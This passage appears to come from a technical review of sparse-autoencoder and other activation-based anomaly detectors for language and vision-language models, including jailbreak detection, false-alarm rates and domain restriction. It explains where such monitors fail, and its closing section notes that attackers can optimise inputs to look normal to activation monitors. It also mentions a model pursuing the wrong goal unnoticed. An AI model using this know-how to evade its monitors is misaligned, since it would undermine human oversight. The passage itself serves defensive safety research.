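The energy score did best at both misspelling levels, but it only modestly outperformed a method that needs no dictionary. At 20% misspellings, the two were almost uncorrelated (−0.07), so they seem to flag different texts, and a detector that used both might catch more. At 80%, the correlation was 0.66.

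Three more dictionaries, trained from different random starts, gave nearly identical results. Detectors at different layers also agreed closely on which texts were unusual. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Suresh and colleagues measured it at 80% misspellings, where a detector can classify almost every text correctly and any two accurate detectors would therefore agree.

### How much of the score is reconstruction error?

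Almost none of the energy score seems to come from reconstruction error. The first term of the formula, which measures that error, equals 1 for an activation with the median error, whereas the mean score on clean stories was 527.9. Misspelling half the words raised the mean score by 40.8, but even if it had doubled every error, the first term would have risen by only about 1. The feature term must therefore supply nearly all of the score and of the rise, unless a few enormous errors pull the mean error far above the median.

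This is an inference from the printed formula. The paper states that both terms are on a similar scale, and the code may differ from the formula. For example, the code might sum the squared error over the 512 numbers in a GPT-2 activation but divide by a median that is averaged per number. The error term would then be about 512, almost the whole score on clean text. Llama's activations have 4,096 numbers, so the same mistake would give an error term of about 4,096. To bring the total down to the reported score of 771.8, the feature term would have to be around −3,300, which would require features that fire on more than half of the examples to outweigh all the others.

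The balance between the formula's terms also depends on arbitrary units. If every activation were ten times as long and the dictionary were rescaled to match, the error and its median would both grow a hundredfold, so the first term would stay the same. The feature strengths would grow tenfold, and so would the second term.

The AUROC of 0.999 is therefore good evidence that heavy misspelling changes which features fire and how strongly, but it doesn't show that the reconstruction error alone would have flagged the misspelled text. Suresh and colleagues report higher error on Shakespeare and poetry but give no figures. Reporting the AUROC of each term separately would show how well the error alone detects these texts.

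### Does the signal predict failure?

A warning signal is more useful if it predicts that the model will make errors. Suresh and colleagues misspelled words in the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. With 5% of words misspelled, Llama's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0%, and more features fired. With three quarters of words misspelled on a version of the exam designed to exclude questions the model might have memorised, accuracy fell from 53.7% to 46.3%, and up to 10% more features fired.

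These are averages over whole exams, so they don't show that the questions with the most extra features were the ones the model got wrong. A warning about an individual answer would require that evidence.

The energy score helped in choosing training data. When Suresh and colleagues fine-tuned the small GPT-2 on misspelled stories, training on high-scoring stories gave a final loss about 3% lower than training on the lowest-scoring tenth. Selecting stories by Mahalanobis distance improved the loss by at most 1.9%, and selecting by entropy improved it by at most 0.3%. High-scoring stories seem to contain more that the model has yet to learn.

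For jailbreaks, Llama 3.1 8B received 9,938 prompts from WildJailbreak. An automated judge labeled 4,571 as successful and 5,367 as failed. Of the 100 features most correlated with success, an average of 10.2 fired on successful jailbreaks and 5.3 on failed ones. A gap is expected because the features were selected for that correlation.

They then tried to separate successful from failed jailbreaks using only the number of extra active features. Their classifier, a one-class support vector machine, learns a boundary around normal examples and treats everything outside it as an anomaly. It was right 67.8% of the time, compared with 54% for always guessing that a jailbreak had failed.

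The test included no harmless prompts, so the false alarm rate is unknown. Suresh and colleagues state that they did not aim to compare harmless with adversarial prompts. Predicting which attacks will succeed could still be useful after another detector has found the attacks.

They also fine-tuned Llama so that its feature strengths on successful jailbreaks moved towards the average on failed ones. On 1,988 new prompts, this cut the success rate from 46% to 7%, with almost no loss on MMLU and slightly fewer refusals of harmless requests. This is a strong result for a defence, but only weak evidence that successful jailbreaks are out of distribution. Training a model to represent jailbreaks like requests it refuses should produce refusals whether or not the original activations were unusual.

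The same method raised exact-match accuracy on questions about error-filled speech transcripts from 49.5% to 58.3%. It also raised accuracy on clean versions of the passages, from 60.0% to 67.9%, so most of the gain may come from something other than correcting an unfamiliar input.

### How many alarms would be real?

To use the score as a warning signal, a developer must choose a threshold. Suresh and colleagues tested thresholds at various numbers of standard deviations above the mean score on clean text. At two standard deviations, the detector for the small GPT-2 passed 97.7% of clean stories and flagged 99.8% of stories with 80% of words misspelled.

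In their test, clean and misspelled stories seem to have been equally common. In deployment, anomalies would probably be rare, and false alarms would then outnumber real ones. If a share $\pi$ of inputs is anomalous, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi \cdot \text{caught}}{\pi \cdot \text{caught} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{false alarm rate}}$$

Suppose one input in a thousand is anomalous. Among a million inputs, the detector flags 998 of the 1,000 anomalies and about 23,000 (2.3%) of the 999,000 normal inputs, so only about 4% of the alarms are real. The table repeats the calculation for other thresholds.

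| Threshold | Clean text passed | Misspelled text caught | False alarms per million inputs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean + 1σ | 85.2% | 100% | 147,900 | 0.7% |
| Mean + 2σ | 97.7% | 99.8% | 23,000 | 4% |
| Mean + 2.5σ | 99.1% | 98.2% | 9,000 | 10% |
| Mean + 3σ | 99.8% | 88.6% | 2,000 | 31% |

Suresh and colleagues report the highest overall accuracy with a threshold of two standard deviations. When anomalies are rare, a developer might prefer a threshold of three. Nearly a third of the alarms would then be real, but the detector would miss 114 of every 1,000 anomalies.

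An alarm that is right 4% of the time would be unacceptable as a reason to block a user, but it can still be useful as a first filter. A slower, more resource-intensive check would then have to examine about 24,000 inputs instead of a million, and the filter would miss only two of the anomalies.

Milder anomalies are much harder to catch. With 20% of words misspelled, the AUROC was 0.815. If the scores of clean and misspelled text follow normal distributions with the same spread, that AUROC means the two-sigma threshold catches only about 23% of the misspelled texts. If one text in a thousand were misspelled this way, about 1% of alarms would be real.

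The false alarm rate also limits other anomaly detectors. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) describes a detector for jailbreaks that make a harmful goal look ordinary. It flags any prompt that scores above the 95th percentile of a sample of about 1,200 harmless prompts, so it flags about 5% of similar harmless prompts. If one prompt in a thousand were a jailbreak, at most 2% of the detector's alarms would be real, even if it caught every jailbreak.

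### Detectors that use the pattern of features

Several detectors use a sparse autoencoder's features and ignore its error altogether. The best-tested ones are for images. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* introduces SAID, which monitors image classifiers trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. It trains TopK autoencoders on several layers of the classifier, then averages the feature strengths for each class at each layer. For a new image, SAID takes the class $\hat{c}$ that the classifier predicts and compares the image's features $f_\ell(x)$ at layer $\ell$ with the average $\mu_{\hat{c},\ell}$ for that class:

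$$S(x) = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell \in L} \frac{f_\ell(x)\cdot \mu_{\hat{c},\ell}}{\lVert f_\ell(x)\rVert\,\lVert \mu_{\hat{c},\ell}\rVert}$$

SAID flags an image as unusual when its average similarity is low. It doesn't use the decoder after training, so it can flag an image that the autoencoder would reconstruct perfectly. It also can't rely on the number of active features, because TopK keeps that number fixed.

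Across eight collections of images from outside ImageNet's classes, SAID had an average AUROC of 0.924 on a vision transformer, compared with 0.894 for the best of seven established methods. On ResNet-50, an older kind of network, its lead was negligible (0.896 against 0.893). It did best on images very unlike ImageNet's photographs, such as handwritten digits (0.986 on the transformer). On SSB-Hard, whose images are close in meaning to ImageNet's, it scored 0.726. With a threshold that accepted 95% of ImageNet images, it also accepted 84% of those in SSB-Hard.

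*Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) examined which features fire on such images. The classifier has to assign a novel image to some familiar class, and the paper found that the image partly activates that class's main features. For example, nature photographs that the classifier mistook for plant pots activated the plant-pot features, but more weakly and more evenly than real plant pots did. Features of an unrelated class hardly fired.

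This partial match suggests why a novel image need not have a large reconstruction error, since the dictionary already has features for much of its content. Oh and colleagues therefore score the shape of the feature pattern. They divide the strengths of the predicted class's main features by their sum and measure the KL divergence from the class's average pattern. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, their detector accepted 41% of novel ones, the lowest rate among the 13 methods in their main comparison. Its AUROC was second best, at 0.873.

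For text, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, use the features that fire together in neighbouring layers. Their aim is to stop an assistant built for one subject from answering questions about another. They average each feature's strength over the tokens of a text, remove features that fire on almost everything, and keep the ten strongest at each layer. From in-scope text alone, they estimate how often feature $j$ is active at one layer when feature $i$ is active at the layer before. A new text's anomaly at layer $\ell$ is the average surprise over all such pairs:

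$$\text{anomaly}_\ell = \underset{(i,\,j)}{\text{mean}}\Big[-\log P\big(\text{feature } j \text{ at layer } \ell \;\big|\; \text{feature } i \text{ at layer } \ell-1\big)\Big]$$

Pairs of features were more informative than single features. In a simpler version that only checked whether features had occurred in the in-scope text, the average AUROC was 0.845 for single features and 0.916 for pairs in adjacent layers. Using triples brought no further gain.

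Their main comparison is with a likelihood-ratio method, which fine-tunes a copy of the language model on in-scope text and measures how much the fine-tuning changes the probability the model assigns to a new text. The table gives the AUROC for Gemma 2 2B.

| In-scope text | Out-of-scope text | Feature transitions | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentences from SST-2, a sentiment dataset | 0.978 | 0.999 |
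| Newsgroup posts | Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.917 | 0.998 |
| One topic from AG News | Its other three topics | 0.88–0.98 | 0.73–0.82 |
| Five kinds of request (SNIPS) | Two other kinds | 0.970 | 0.975 |
| 150 kinds of request (CLINC150) | Requests outside all 150 | 0.739 | 0.866 |

Feature transitions did clearly better on news topics and clearly worse on CLINC150, whose categories range from banking to mechanical instructions. Shaheen and Mendelson suggest that the dictionary's features are too coarse to distinguish so many specific requests. Feature transitions did better on CLINC150 with the larger Gemma 2 9B (0.836), almost matching that model's likelihood ratio (0.849).

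Some of the errors on news topics were reasonable. After training on business articles, the detector accepted articles about quarterly losses at Gateway and higher profits at Intel. The dataset labels these as science and technology, but a business reader would probably want them.

Shaheen and Mendelson also tried a similar method on raw activations. Its AUROC averaged 0.753, compared with 0.912 for the same sequence model on dictionary features. This suggests that the features help, although the test put raw activations at a disadvantage by keeping only the 32 strongest numbers at each layer and discarding their exact values. The test does not show that the features beat a method designed for raw activations, such as the Mahalanobis distance.

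In these text experiments, "out of scope" means outside the subject that an operator has chosen. A film review may still be ordinary input for the dictionary, which could reconstruct it as well as a newsgroup post. Reconstruction error would then be useless for detecting out-of-scope text, but the pattern of features could still identify the subject.

### Reconstruction error on a safety representation

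Reconstruction error has worked very well as an alarm in a narrower setting. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* applies an ordinary autoencoder to models that take both images and text. At each layer, a linear classifier estimates the probability that the model treats the input as unsafe. The autoencoder then reconstructs the list of these probabilities, one for each layer with an accurate classifier, rather than the activations themselves.

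The classifiers were trained on 100 pairs of safe and plainly harmful inputs, and the autoencoder on 320 safe inputs, with no jailbreaks in either set. The average AUROC across five kinds of jailbreak was 0.9999 for each of three models.

When the researchers gave the autoencoder raw activations from all layers instead, the average AUROC fell to between 0.151 and 0.483, depending on the model. Values below 0.5 mean the autoencoder usually reconstructed jailbreaks better than safe inputs, as sometimes happens with images from outside an autoencoder's training data. A developer who treated high error as a sign of danger would mostly have flagged harmless inputs.

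The safety classifiers were therefore necessary but not sufficient. Replacing the autoencoder with a threshold on each layer's probability gave an average AUROC between 0.710 and 0.879. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), which presents a closely related detector, explains that the safety representations of safe and attacked inputs overlap. The autoencoder reduces each representation to one number, its reconstruction error, which makes the two groups easier to separate.

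These detectors start from numbers that already describe harm, so an unusual pattern in them has a good chance of being relevant. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text reconstructs everything in the activation, including topic, grammar, style and position, and an unusual value of any of these can raise the error. To apply the same idea to a sparse autoencoder, one would measure only the part of the error that lies along safety-related directions.

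### Novel inputs and harmful ones

Even the vision-language detector reacted to harmless inputs that were merely new. Its developers set the threshold at the 90th percentile of the error on MOAT, a set of harmless questions about images. They then measured the error on two other harmless sets, SEED-Bench and MM-Vet2. The figures below are for LLaVA, one of the three models.

| Inputs | Mean reconstruction error |
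|---|---|
| SEED-Bench (harmless) | 0.010 |
| MOAT (harmless, used to set the threshold) | 0.024 |
| *Alarm threshold* | *0.075* |
| MM-Vet2 (harmless) | 0.107 |
| Five kinds of jailbreak | 0.48–0.90 |

The average error on MM-Vet2 was above the threshold for all three models. There must therefore have been some false alarms, but the average does not show exactly how many, because a few large errors may account for much of it. The AUROC with MM-Vet2 as the harmless set was still between 0.968 and 0.982, because most jailbreaks had even larger errors. A high AUROC means that some threshold would work well for a given mixture of inputs, but a threshold chosen on one harmless set may not suit another.

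The choice of harmless prompts matters for other signals too. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) detects jailbreaks from the way entropy changes across a model's layers. It separated harmful prompts more easily from the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak than from those in UltraChat, a set of ordinary conversations. The harmless prompts in JailbreakBench were much harder to separate from harmful ones. Reconstruction error could likewise look excellent or poor if it were tested on only one of these collections, depending on which one was used.

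A developer can reduce false alarms by training the dictionary on more kinds of harmless text, such as other languages, code and misspelled messages. But this also gives the dictionary more features for reconstructing an attack. If the new text includes crime fiction, for instance, a jailbreak disguised as a crime story may have a lower reconstruction error than before.

Harmful behaviour can also come from familiar activations, as with a fluent jailbreak built from common features. In a new situation, a model may pursue the wrong goal because it processes the situation like a familiar one. Its activations would then look ordinary, and the reconstruction error could stay low even though a warning was needed.

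Finally, attackers can optimise inputs to look normal to a monitor. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports that this can defeat detectors that rely on internal activations.
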